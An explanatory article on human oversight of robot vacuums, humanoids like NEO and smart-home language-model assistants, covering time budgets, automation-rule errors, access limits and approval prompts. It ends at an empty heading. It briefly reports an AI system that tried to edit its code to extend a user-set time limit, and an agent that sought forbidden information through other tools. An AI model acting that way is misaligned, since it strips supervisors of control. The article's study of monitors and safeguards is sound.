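# Human oversight of everyday robots and smart-home AI

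## The machines, their supervisors and what counts as supervision

Human oversight is a person's ability to know what a system is doing, judge it and change the outcome, before, during or after it acts. Engineers and regulators developed the idea for aircraft, power stations and factories, where a trained operator is paid to watch a control panel. Conditions for oversight are much worse in everyday life. A robot vacuum runs while its owner is at work, and a language model turns the heating down after a half-heard request. Makers of humanoid robots want to sell machines that fold towels near toddlers. Each of these systems has a nominal supervisor, usually the person who bought it, but how much that person can do about a mistake varies greatly between systems.

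### What the machines can do wrong

Robot vacuums are the most common of these machines. iRobot put the first Roomba on sale in 2002, and manufacturers now sell millions of vacuums every year. They are slow, light and close to the floor, so a typical mishap is a cable wound round the brush or dog mess spread across a carpet. Many also carry cameras, which can expose private images of the home. In 2020, development versions of one Roomba photographed the homes of people who had agreed to test them, and workers hired to label the pictures shared some in closed social media groups, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on home robots. Robot mowers navigate in much the same way, but they have blades underneath that can injure a child's foot.

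Delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries along pavements at about walking pace. Thousands are in use, mostly on university campuses and in parts of some cities. They can harm people by bumping into them or by stopping in their way, for instance on a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. The person blocked did not buy the robot and has no app to move it.

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities, with fleets in the thousands. They are heavy and fast enough to kill people. Their operators have published figures on how remote staff supervise them, and these are the best available evidence on some questions about supervising machines in the home. In both settings, a remote person uses a video feed to respond when a machine needs guidance. But a taxi company owns its vehicles, trains its staff and works on mapped roads under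 traffic law. None of this is true of a household, where the layout also changes whenever someone moves the furniture.

Here, a home assistant is a language-model system that takes spoken or written requests and operates household devices. Amazon and Google have been moving their voice assistants onto language models since 2025, so people can get the technology through speakers and phones they already own. An assistant has no robotic arm, but it can control the locks, heating and oven. It can also write automation rules, which are stored instructions of the form "if this happens, do that" that the connected home carries out unattended. It may make an error that takes effect immediately, such as unlocking the wrong door, or write a faulty rule that goes unnoticed until the weather turns freezing.

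*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data Society, explains that such errors can arise when the model turns a user's goal into a plan or when connected tools carry out that plan. It adds that the user delegates decisions as well as labour. Someone who asks an assistant to "make the house comfortable for the baby tonight" leaves it to choose the temperature, the rooms and perhaps whether the window stays open.

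Humanoid robots for the home are the newest of these machines and the hardest to count, because nearly all the large figures for them are orders or plans. NEO, a soft-bodied robot that is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, is the clearest example. Its maker, 1X (2026), announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California had begun full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year and a plan to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. The company also said that it sold out its first year's capacity, over 10,000 units, within five days of the launch in October 2025. However, a reservation requires only a refundable deposit of $200 towards the $20,000 price, so it is not a completed sale.

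The first robots went to 1X's own laboratory and its employees' homes. Smartmania expected some American customers to receive theirs before the end of 2026, with other countries to follow from 2027. In the autumn, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News) still described the product as on pre-order, so delivery to a paying customer remains unconfirmed. Tesla is further behind with its own humanoid, Optimus. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Elon Musk now targets late 2027 for customer deliveries and cites the hands, durability and the AI as the obstacles.

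The Californian maker Figure published results in September 2026 from 30 homes in which its robots had not trained. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Market Business News reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures. The 44% failure rate measures unfinished chores, not danger, but it does affect workload, because an owner whose robot fails at nearly half its chores has to keep checking on it.

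NEO was even less independent in its first public trials. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. At one early press trial, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, Smartmania reports. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has since promised that NEO will do most tasks autonomously during 2026, but concedes that the quality will not be great at first.

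Factories protect people from clumsy, powerful machines partly by keeping them apart. BMW ran a Figure humanoid for ten months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and by its account the pilot included extra safety barriers and partitions. A family cannot close off its kitchen in this way, so more of the protection has to come from the robot's design and from whoever is supervising it.

### Who supervises

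Three kinds of supervisor are available: a member of the household, a remote worker whom the maker employs, and a public authority.

The household member knows things that no one else does, such as which child climbs and which door sticks. That person is also untrained, often absent and under no obligation to watch. The EU's AI Act, whose definition of oversight concerns high-risk systems, does not require private end-users to oversee anything, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out in a talk. The talk is included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. She leaves open what should happen when no organisation stands between maker and user, as with smart toys. The same seems true of most household robots.

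Different people may supervise a machine in the same home. The buyer has the app, but the person in the room when something goes wrong may be a grandparent, a cleaner or a nine-year-old. A test that assumes the buyer is present will make the machine look better than it is.

A remote worker can have training, a rota and proper controls. In NEO's scheduled sessions, for example, the owner lets a 1X employee guide the robot. The worker sees only what the cameras show, after a delay (latency), and how well they can supervise depends a good deal on how many machines they are watching. The connection can also fail. SlashGear reports that a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its remote operator had disconnected.

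Public authorities can demand records, order a recall or forbid a function, but they act over months and do not watch individual machines. They can see a pattern across ten thousand homes that would look like bad luck in any one of them.

Software helps all three. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system's planned or current actions and can block, stop or report them. It can react in milliseconds, but people must first decide what it checks for and then deal with what it reports. It cannot be held responsible for the outcome, so it is only an aid to a supervisor.

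### Control and oversight

People use "oversight" for two different activities, and a household needs to know which one it has. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls them "control" and "oversight", and uses "supervision" for the two together. Control is operational and happens before or during the action, to prevent a failure. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives against further ones. This is narrower than the usual sense of "human oversight", which covers both activities. "Review" is a plainer word for the narrower sense.

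At home, marking a zone on the map that the vacuum may not enter is control in advance, and so is 1X's decision to block cooking on the first NEO robots. Shouting "stop" is control during the action. Reading the door lock's history the next morning is review, and so is a regulator's investigation after a fire.

Manheim and Homewood also observe that oversight intended to prevent harm ends up needing control. Their example is anomaly detection, where software alerts a person who then steps in. For instance, a phone alert at night that the back door is open may prevent a burglary if the owner can lock the door from the app. Without that control, an owner in another country would learn the time of the burglary but be unable to prevent it.

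The paper then states that control requires either limits clearly defined beforehand or immediate human judgement about what is acceptable. Low-level machinery such as a fuel-injection pump works too fast for human judgement, but it can rely entirely on defined limits because engineers can describe every relevant situation in advance. A home with children, pets and visitors is hard to describe that completely. When the limits don't cover a situation, someone has to judge it on the spot, and a fast machine leaves very little time to do so. Much of the difficulty in supervising home robots comes from this combination. Robot vacuums mostly avoid the problem because they are harmless, but it remains for humanoids.

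What counts as supervision also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood show that a factory line with a human quality inspector can count as a machine plus an overseer, or as a single system with a person inside it. NEO under remote guidance has the same ambiguity. The 1X employee can count as a trained supervisor for the household, or as part of the product, in which case the household also has to supervise a stranger who can act in the home through the robot. Both descriptions are fair, and a maker that uses only the first leaves out the need to supervise the employee.

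### Four conditions

A person is a supervisor in name only unless they understand the system, can see what it does, can change it, and have enough time.

Passi and Singh list similar components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge means a realistic picture of what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation covers its intermediate steps as well as its results. Control includes limiting its tools and requiring confirmation, while intervention means stepping in promptly to pause it, redirect it or undo its actions. They argue that intervention depends on the other three, yet in the systems they examined, builders mostly supplied intervention and some control and neglected knowledge and observation. A confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the system has done.

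Their list treats time as a quality of good intervention. For a machine that moves, time should be considered separately, because speed and distance determine how much time is available to intervene, regardless of how the screen is designed or the manual is written.

The evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory, not from homes. In one of the laboratory's benchmark tasks, an AI agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The final numbers fell within tolerance, so the scientists at first thought the run had succeeded. When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. Experts with the records in front of them nearly missed this error, so a tired parent may well miss a similar one at home. But household tasks are easier to check, since anybody can try a door handle to see whether the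 lock worked.

The comparison is closer for assistants that carry out long chains of steps. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating AI agents, was given one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. If a home assistant scheduled the heating that way, its owner would have a complete record of what it did but in practice would be unable to follow it.

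Supervisors similarly lack real power if the system can change the limits they set. The same primer describes an experimental research system, The AI Scientist, whose users could cap the running time of an experiment. When experiments overran during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A household that sets a maximum oven temperature has power over the oven only if the assistant cannot change the setting.

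Langer and colleagues offer an alternative to the four-part test: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two are close to that test's knowledge, sight and power. The others concern the supervisor's own state and motives, which an engineer's list tends to omit. Self-control, on a natural reading, rules out a supervisor who is half asleep or drunk. Fitting intentions matter in a home because a jealous partner may know the system thoroughly, see everything it sees and have all evening to use it, and so easily pass the four-part test. That test measures whether someone is able to supervise, so a household has to ask separately whether that person should.

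### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of danger and the harm. Noticing, deciding and acting must all happen within it. For a part moving at a steady speed, the time budget is the distance divided by the speed.

In an invented example, a robot's arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a child 0.5 metres away, leaving one second to intervene. An adult who is expecting a flash of light needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button in response, and surprise makes everyone slower. Someone who has to find a phone, unlock it and open an app would be too late. A parent within reach may be able to act in time, probably by pulling the child away rather than trying to stop the robot.

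If an assistant sets the thermostat to 10 degrees on a winter evening, the house cools over hours, and anyone who notices in that time can correct the setting with one sentence. The time to intervene is thousands of times longer than in the previous example, but that doesn't help if the family is away for the week and nobody checks.

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second is slow for a humanoid. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists its humanoid's walking speed as 1.4 metres per second and its top hand speed as 8.0.

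| Illustration | Speed | Distance | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow robot arm and a child | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 1 second |
| NEO walking, at 1X's listed speed | 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.36 seconds |
| NEO's hand, at its listed maximum | 8.0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.06 seconds |
| Driverless taxi in a city street | 50 km/h | 20 m | 1.4 seconds |
| Thermostat at 10 degrees in winter | – | – | Hours |

The hand figure is a maximum from a specification sheet. A robot that takes a minute to bring a bottle of water is clearly not moving at that speed, and the soft body and low-inertia drives are meant to make a collision less serious. But no person can intervene in six hundredths of a second. If the hardware can move that fast near someone, safety has to depend on measures already in place, such as a speed limit or a padded surface. A remote worker has even less time to react, because the picture takes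 time to arrive and the command takes time to reach the robot.

Having enough time is no guarantee that the supervisor will use it well. The steps come one after another, so their chances multiply. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a supervisor notices 80% of dangerous failures, judges 90% of those correctly, and acts in time on 70% of the ones judged correctly:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504

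None of the three figures looks alarming, but when they are multiplied together, about half the failures get through. The calculation also shows which improvements would help most. Perfect judgement would raise the total only to 0.56, while raising timely action from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to about 0.65. With the fast arm, the chance of acting in time is close to zero, so training people to notice and judge failures better will not help. With the thermostat, judging and acting are easy, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether somebody notices the failure.

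A second supervisor of the same quality would raise the share of failures caught to about three quarters, provided the two missed failures independently of each other. Often, though, they will miss the same ones. For example, if a parent and a remote worker both watch the robot's camera feed, neither can see what the camera doesn't show.

### Supervisors who only take the blame

There is a serious case that naming a human supervisor can do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little real control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. Ben Green, who studied policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that the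 requirement then lends legitimacy to systems that should not have been in use at all.

Passi and Singh extend the worry to AI agents. They quote OpenAI, which assured users when it launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025 that "you're always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions and lets them interrupt. A smart-home assistant with the same safeguards might ask at a busy moment whether it may unlock the side door, and the owner might tap "allow" without knowing that the request came from a faulty rule. The record would then show the owner's approval as the only human decision.

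The objection is right about that owner, but removing the supervisor would not necessarily help the household, since the door would then be open and nobody would have had even a poor chance to refuse. Still, responsibility should depend on ability. The psychologist Markus Langer and the philosopher Sarah Sterz argue in the Dagstuhl report that an overseer is effective if and only if that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning person who could not have been effective was not morally responsible. On this view, a maker cannot shift the blame to a customer by adding a button unless it first shows that a customer with that button can do the job.

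That can be tested. Langer and colleagues propose measuring how often overseers detect erroneous outputs and override them, and comparing different designs of the same oversight task. For a home robot, this might mean staging failures in front of ordinary adults who are also cooking dinner, then counting how many failures they notice, judge correctly and stop in time. These measurements would replace the three invented figures above. Green similarly wants institutions to produce evidence that a proposed form of human oversight works before they rely on it.

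Passi and Singh would add that supervisors need authority, training and time, and they assign much of the duty to provide these to the organisation that deploys the system. This advice fits a laboratory better than a home, because no employer gives a parent protected hours to watch the robot or trains a grandfather to supervise it. The maker has to supply what a workplace would, or design the machine to need less of it. If a test shows that no one in the room could have acted within the time budget, the maker has to move the safeguard earlier, into the limits on what the machine may do.

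## Setting limits before the machine acts

A limit set in advance works even when nobody is in the room, and it can restrain a robot's hand that moves too fast for anyone to stop. But somebody has to foresee the danger. Homes have five main kinds of limit, which are enforced in different ways.

| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rule | Household member, or an assistant on request | The hub or online service that runs the rule | Ambiguous wording, a faulty sensor, a clash with another rule |
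| Forbidden room or hours | Household member, in the app | The robot's own map and clock | The robot misjudges its position, or the family's routine changes |
| Restricted access to devices | Household member or installer | The hub, which rejects commands that lack permission | The permission is too broad, or another route leads to the same device |
| Cap on speed or force | Maker | Motor controllers and mechanical design | The harm comes from something else, such as a fall |
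| Blocked task | Maker | The machine's software | A permitted task creates the same danger |

A forbidden zone on a vacuum's map works only if the household agrees who may draw it and the robot tracks its location correctly. If someone carries the robot upstairs and it keeps using the downstairs map, the zone will be in the wrong place. The zone also limits only where the vacuum can drive, so one with a camera can still film through an open bathroom door from the hall. Time limits depend on the household keeping to a routine. A vacuum allowed to run only between nine and three, when the house is normally empty, will still start on a day when a child is home ill. Shutting a door keeps the robot out of a room without any software, but few owners want to go round shutting doors for a robot.

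Makers can build caps on speed and force into the motor controllers, where an AI model's mistakes cannot override them. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so the 30 kg NEO carries about 29 joules at its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and only about 7 joules at half that speed. Halving the speed also doubles the time budget. But these caps do not limit the energy of a fall. If the robot tips over and its centre of mass drops by, say, 0.8 metres, the fall releases roughly 235 joules, eight times its walking energy. The caps also do not make it safe for the robot's hand to carry a pan of boiling water.

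1X blocked the first NEO from cooking outright, but blocking a task doesn't stop the same dangers from arising during other tasks. A robot that may not cook but may tidy the kitchen could leave a tea towel on a hot hob. Forbidding it to put anything on the hob would cover that case, provided the robot can recognise a hob.

### Events and states

Automation rules leave the most to the household, and much of the trouble with them comes from the word "if". It can refer to an event that happens at one moment, such as the door opening, or a state that lasts, such as the door being open. A rule triggered by an event runs once, when the event occurs. If the trigger is a state, it is less clear whether the action starts as soon as the state begins or at any time during it, and whether it ends when the state ends. Huang and Cakmak (2015) point out in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action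 Programming* that actions differ as well. An email is gone once sent and a coffee machine stops by itself, but a heater that a rule turns on stays on until something turns it off.

Two online studies of American crowdworkers tested how people handle these differences. About half the participants had never programmed, and only one had used IFTTT, the popular service for such rules. In the first study, 60 people read ready-made rules and said when each action would start and end. When an event such as a doorbell turned the lights on, 56% expected them to stay on. When the trigger was a state such as rain, only a third did.

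In the second study, 42 people wrote rules themselves. One task was to keep the thermostat off unless the temperature outside fell below 40°F (about 4°C). Thirty-three wrote the rule that turns the heating on, but only six wrote both that rule and one to turn it off, without which the heating would have run into the spring.

The same people also judged a rule that unlocks the front door for ten seconds if the doorbell rings and the time is 3:00 pm. Twenty-eight of the 42 said they would use it to let in visitors expected at three. As written, the rule works only if the bell rings at exactly 3:00, which almost never happens, so a guest who rings at 3:04 stays outside. That failure is harmless and the family would discover it the first time, whereas the thermostat error costs money for months before anyone looks.

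Zancanaro et al. (2022) found evidence that using "when" for events and "while" for states helps people tell the two apart. Clearer wording doesn't help when everyone understands a rule but its effects depend on another rule.

### A smoke alarm in an empty house

A family might set two rules for its front door. The door locks when the last person leaves, and it unlocks when a detector senses smoke, so that people can get out and firefighters can get in. Both rules are sensible and use events correctly.

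The family leaves at half past eight and the door locks. At two in the afternoon, dust sets off a faulty detector and the door unlocks. It stays unlocked until evening, because the locking rule runs only when somebody leaves and everybody has already left. Every rule has worked as written. A third rule could make this worse. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that switches off a security camera when the door unlocks, which a family might want for privacy when they come home. With that rule, the false alarm would also stop the recording.

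One fix is to make the locking rule keep the door locked for as long as nobody is home. The two rules then conflict whenever the alarm sounds in an empty house, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. If the locking rule does, firefighters arrive at a locked door. Another fix is to apply the smoke rule only while somebody is home. But many homes detect presence from people's phones, so the system may miss a grandfather asleep upstairs without one.

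A third repair requires two detectors to agree. Suppose each gives two false alarms a year, lasting five minutes each. If the alarms are independent, the expected number of overlaps in a year is

2 × 2 × 2 × 5 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00008

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year and the first 2 counts the two possible orders. That is about one overlap in 13,000 years. In practice, building dust can set off both detectors on the same afternoon, so the true rate will be much higher. The door will also open later in a real fire that begins beside one of them. The family is choosing between burglary and fire here, and no way of phrasing the rule removes the choice.

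### How well households write and repair rules

McCall and her co-authors surveyed 447 Americans who had smart-home devices, about 60% of whom had used some form of automation. One group filled in templates for conditions that should always hold in a home. Seventy-four percent correctly expressed that the windows should be closed when it rains, and 51% that the dryer should stay off until 5 pm, but only 28% that a room should be cooler than 73°F at night.

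Success depended heavily on wording. For the windows, 98% of people succeeded with a template that began "I always want" or "I never want", compared with 37% for one about two states that should "occur together". Even so, stating conditions may be easier than writing rules. In a study by the developers of AutoTap, the tool from which some of these templates came, novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they described the behaviour they wanted and let the software produce the rules.

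McCall and colleagues tested whether people could spot faulty combinations of rules. They explained a pattern, gave an example and asked which of four sets of rules contained it, so guessing would have scored 25%. When the pattern was one rule setting off another, as with the door and the camera, 37% found it. When it was rules that can run at the same time and do opposite things, 51% found it on a first attempt and 48% on a second. Up to 83% found redundant rules, but these are the least dangerous of the patterns.

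People did better once they knew something was wrong. When told that a tool had found a broken rule, 80% could repair the rule for a door lock, 84% the rule for lights that signal smoke, and 53% the rule for temperature. A detailed account of the events leading to the fault made no significant difference. Households probably find it harder to discover a fault than to repair it.

Smaller studies have found the same difficulty. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) identifies ten classes of error, from timing mistakes to false expectations, and describes a test with 153 people in which half the rules contained an error. Most classes of error made it harder for participants to predict what a rule would do. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had 30 people experience the faults in a simulated house with 162 devices. The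 starting rules were nearly right; one, for example, sometimes opened the bedroom shade while the occupants slept. Over 84 hours of work, participants without extra tools were often unable to fix the rules. Participants did significantly better with software that proposed repairs based on moments they had marked as wrong or actions they had reversed by hand.

Those tools need a history of misbehaviour to learn from. A shade that opens at night produces one within a week, but a rule triggered by smoke may not run for years, and its first mistake may be a serious one.

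In the survey, 92% rated home safety as important, but fewer than 6% mentioned it when describing what their own rules were for, or would be for. More mentioned comfort (69%) and security (54%). People seem to expect safety to be built into the home. If so, makers should supply safety rules as defaults and test them against the comfort rules that families will add.

### When a language model writes the rule

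A home assistant replaces the templates and menus with ordinary speech. When someone says "keep the hall warm when it's cold out", the model has to choose the temperature, the sensor and when to turn the heating off. A competent model could prevent the most common mistake in Huang and Cakmak's thermostat task by adding the missing "off" rule. But a model could also translate the request literally and reproduce the mistake in code that the user will never read.

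Asking the resident to check the result is of limited help. The surveys above largely tested whether people can read rules, and people often could not. A more promising design has software examine the rule before it takes effect. SecureTAP, a conversational assistant by Di Serio, Gallo and Paternò (2025), helps people create automations in ordinary language and checks them for security problems. Such a check can find a contradiction, but it cannot take into account that the grandfather has no phone unless somebody enters that information.

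Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected language models to Home Assistant, a widely used open-source hub. Their agent switched real lights on and off and wrote working automation rules, but they don't report how many attempts failed. They tested direct commands more carefully, using 250 requests from the hardest category of the HomeBench benchmark, where each request mixes valid and invalid instructions for several devices. The best model scored 89.9% after automatic prompt tuning, and the weakest 37.7%.

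The 89.9% is an F1 score, which combines the share of issued commands that were correct with the share of required commands that the model issued. It gives partial credit. Suppose a request needs four commands, to lock two doors and turn off two heaters, and the assistant carries out three and forgets the back door. Every command it issued was correct and it issued three-quarters of those required, so its F1 score is

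2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.86

Here, a score of 86% leaves the house unlocked. After a direct command, the resident can at least check the door, but a stored rule that omits locking it will repeat the mistake every night.

### Restricting what the assistant can reach

Even if nobody can guarantee which requests the model will send, the household can limit which ones the hub accepts. Home Assistant's standard connection for language models lets a model act only on devices the owner has exposed to it, through a fixed set of request types, and does not let it do administrative work. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found this too restrictive for an agent meant to repair broken automations, so they built a wider connection with its own limits.

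They wrote each of the agent's tools by hand, so the agent could call only the functions they had chosen. Every call needed a temporary digital pass (a token) that an authorised user could revoke from the settings page at any moment. They withheld access to the operating system and network settings, and connected only dummy devices and a few non-critical real ones, such as a smart light.

When told to enter the forbidden parts of the system, the agent failed, as intended. However, it also tried to get the same information through the tools it had. Those attempts failed too, but the trial was informal, with no count of attempts and no determined attacker. A hub that refuses the command is still a stronger barrier than the time limit that the research agent tried to edit, because the hub's refusal doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

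Indirect routes are harder to close in a real home. Suppose the owner denies an assistant access to the front door lock but lets it write automation rules. If the hub runs those rules with the household's full powers, the assistant can write one that unlocks the door. The route may also be physical. If a house has a rule that opens a window above 28 degrees, an assistant that controls only the heater can open the window by warming the room. To keep the assistant away from the lock, the owner therefore has to check every rule that operates the lock and everything that can trigger those rules. In McCall's study, 37% of participants could recognise this sort of chain.

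Revocation is quick once someone presses the button, but someone first has to notice that the assistant is misbehaving.

### Searching for bad combinations by simulation

People are poor at spotting chains of rules that trigger one another, but a computer can simulate them in a model of the home and look for problems before the family starts using the rules. By contrast, a check made while the machine runs catches a violation only as it begins. In *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019) let people step through such a simulation one rule at a time. This helped the 15 users who tried it find and understand problems, but with such a small sample, the result is only encouraging.

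A simulated house also needs simulated people, because residents open windows and override heaters. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play them. The method is a form of fuzzing, or feeding a system many varied inputs to try to provoke a failure. The researchers modelled one room with seven devices and used real outdoor weather from Natick, Massachusetts, for 2018 to 2023. Every 30 minutes of simulated time, a language model received the time, temperature, humidity and device settings and chose new settings. Every minute, a checker tested ten conditions, including that the heater and air conditioner never run together.

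The checker turns each condition into a number that is negative when the home breaks it. For the condition that humidity (H) should stay between 30% and 80% while people are home, the score is

−min(P₁, max((H − 80)/H, (30 − H)/30))

where P₁ is 1 if someone is home and −1 if not. At 90% humidity with someone home, the larger of the two fractions is 0.11 and the score is −0.11, a violation. At 60% the score is 0.33 and all is well. Dividing the number of violations by the number of checks gives a violation rate.

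With no resident making choices, only four of the ten conditions ever failed. When a language model played the resident, all ten were violated more often. The conditions most at risk were the temperature range, the humidity range and the requirement that the window be closed when everyone is out. Without a resident, failures were more common in cold weather, while with simulated residents they were more common in hot months and in January. A family that tests its rules for only two weeks in May would therefore learn little about how well they work during the rest of the year.

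It is doubtful that these models behave like residents. Li and colleagues did not compare them with real people, and the models they used, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. Some of what looks like human unpredictability may be model error. In the instructions, 1 meant "on" for most devices but "closed" for windows, so a model that mixed up the two codes would leave a window open, and the checker would record this as risky behaviour by the resident. One sample answer that the researchers supplied as a good example treats a room at 0°C as if it were at 16°C. They suggest that the larger Vicuna model broke more conditions than the smaller one because its behaviour was more complex, but simple error explains this at least as well.

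Even the list of conditions contains the kind of mistake that the user studies found. In English, one condition requires the heater to be off when the temperature is above a threshold and no one is home, but the formula beside it uses "or" instead of "and". Under that formula, the heater must be off whenever the house is empty, even in a Massachusetts winter, when the pipes would freeze.

The violation rates therefore don't show how often real homes become unsafe. The method is still useful for finding faults, because a real person might also leave the window open, even if for a different reason. But the model covers only temperature and humidity in one room, so it could not reveal the smoke-alarm problem, which involves a lock and a faulty sensor.

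### What can be ruled out beforehand

Makers and households can rule out a hazard in advance if the action that causes it is always wrong, or if the household is willing to do without that action. For example, a maker can cap the speed of a robot's hand near a toddler, because nobody needs it to move at full speed there. A family that never wants the assistant to use the oven can deny it access, provided that no automation rule can operate the oven either. These limits are most reliable when something outside the AI model enforces them, such as a motor controller, the smart-home hub or a closed door.

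It is hard to set a fixed rule for unlocking the front door because the same command is right in a fire but wrong during a burglary. Similarly, turning off the heating in an empty house saves money in May but can burst the pipes in January. More rules can cover more of these cases, but each exception needs a sensor to recognise it, and that sensor may have failed.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested whether language models can judge situations that no rule foresaw, using failures such as power cuts, disagreeing sensors and threats to life. On the 25 cases they scored, the models' average F1 ranged from 33% to 49%. The researchers conclude that agents which act, observe the result and try again did better than models answering once, but the margins of error overlap too much to show it. They chose models partly for low cost, and stronger ones may do better. On these results, though, a household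 should not let a model decide alone whether to unlock the door when one smoke detector sounds and the other stays silent. A person has to judge that case when it arises, and an approval prompt is one way to ask them.

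## Asking a person to approve an action

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse a particular action before a machine carries it out. If one smoke detector sounds in an empty house while the other stays silent, a home assistant could message the owner at work and ask whether to unlock the front door. The owner may remember that a plasterer was sanding the landing that morning, which no sensor in the house can report. But the prompt helps only if the owner sees it in time, understands it and doesn't tap "allow" out of habit. Each prompt also takes some attention, so the system needs a way to decide which actions deserve one.

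### Fixed lists and case-by-case decisions

Software can run an action, refuse it or ask a person about it. The simplest way to choose is with fixed lists. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the software blocks anything on a deny list, runs anything on an allow list and asks a person about the rest. Designers sort the actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. In a home, the deny list might include turning on the oven while everyone is out, and the allow list might include turning on the lamps. The software would ask a person before unlocking a door.

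A household can read such lists and learn what to expect. But the lists treat every use of a command alike, so a request to unlock the door at four in the afternoon, when a child comes home from school, prompts the same question as one at three in the morning. A case-by-case system considers who made the request and what has happened so far, and could ask only about the request at three in the morning. However, it will sometimes judge wrongly, and its owner may not be able to correct it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only an automatic reviewer as an alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it.

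Some products combine the two methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode does this in Claude Code, the AI company's programming assistant. Tools that only read information run without a check. So do edits to files in the current project, because programmers can review and reverse them. A separate AI model judges nearly everything else. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions users have granted, such as permission to run any Python program, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Home automation rules create a similar gap if the assistant can edit them without approval.

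### Training a model to decide when to ask

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to make these decisions for office software. Before each action, the model receives the user's request, the steps so far, the proposed action and any stored notes about the user's preferences. It outputs a decision to execute, ask or refuse, along with a reason and, if the decision is to ask, the question.

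The researchers used fourteen patterns to define the right answers. The right answer is to ask when the action is not harmful in itself but a vital detail is missing, the target is ambiguous, the requester's authority is unclear, nobody has checked the current state, or a single step would have a large, irreversible effect. For example, "Give Sam a door code" could fit the first two cases if the owner mentions no end date and knows two Sams. The right answer is to refuse when no instruction can excuse the action, as with stealing passwords or destroying audit records.

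To collect examples, Chen and colleagues ran an AI agent on nine working services, including team chat, health records and a password manager. They held back the email service for a separate test and added cases from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. This gave 7,767 records for training and 1,436 for testing. They compared the result with 18 other models, three of which appear here:

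| Model | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked | Refused when it should have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

Safety Sentry was trained on labels made with the same guidelines as the test, and the other models were not, so part of its lead comes from training it to match the researchers' judgements. On the unfamiliar email service, it scored 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and its rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%.

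A threshold controls how readily the model asks. Suppose it gives "execute" a probability of 0.60, "ask" 0.30 and "refuse" 0.10. It leaves refusal aside, because that isn't the most likely answer, and compares the other two:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) ≈ 0.67

The system asks when the threshold is 0.68 but acts when it is 0.50. A maker could therefore set a higher threshold for locks than for lamps without retraining the model. The researchers chose their main threshold, 0.68, using the test set, which can make results look better than they are, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave almost the same error rates.

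These error rates would feel worse at home, because most household actions are routine, whereas about a third of the test actions needed a question. Suppose that of 100 actions, four need a question and 96 should run without one. At a 5.1% error rate, the model would ask about five needless questions and at most four useful ones. At the rate from the email test, it would ask about 16 needless ones.

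Stored preferences could remove some of these questions, but they need upkeep. In a smaller test, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes about the user were contradictory or out of date. In a home, this happens as soon as two adults disagree or a cleaner leaves. The check took 1.57 seconds per step, which hardly matters for a door lock but is longer than the total time available for a slow robot arm half a metre from a child.

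### The Oversight Game

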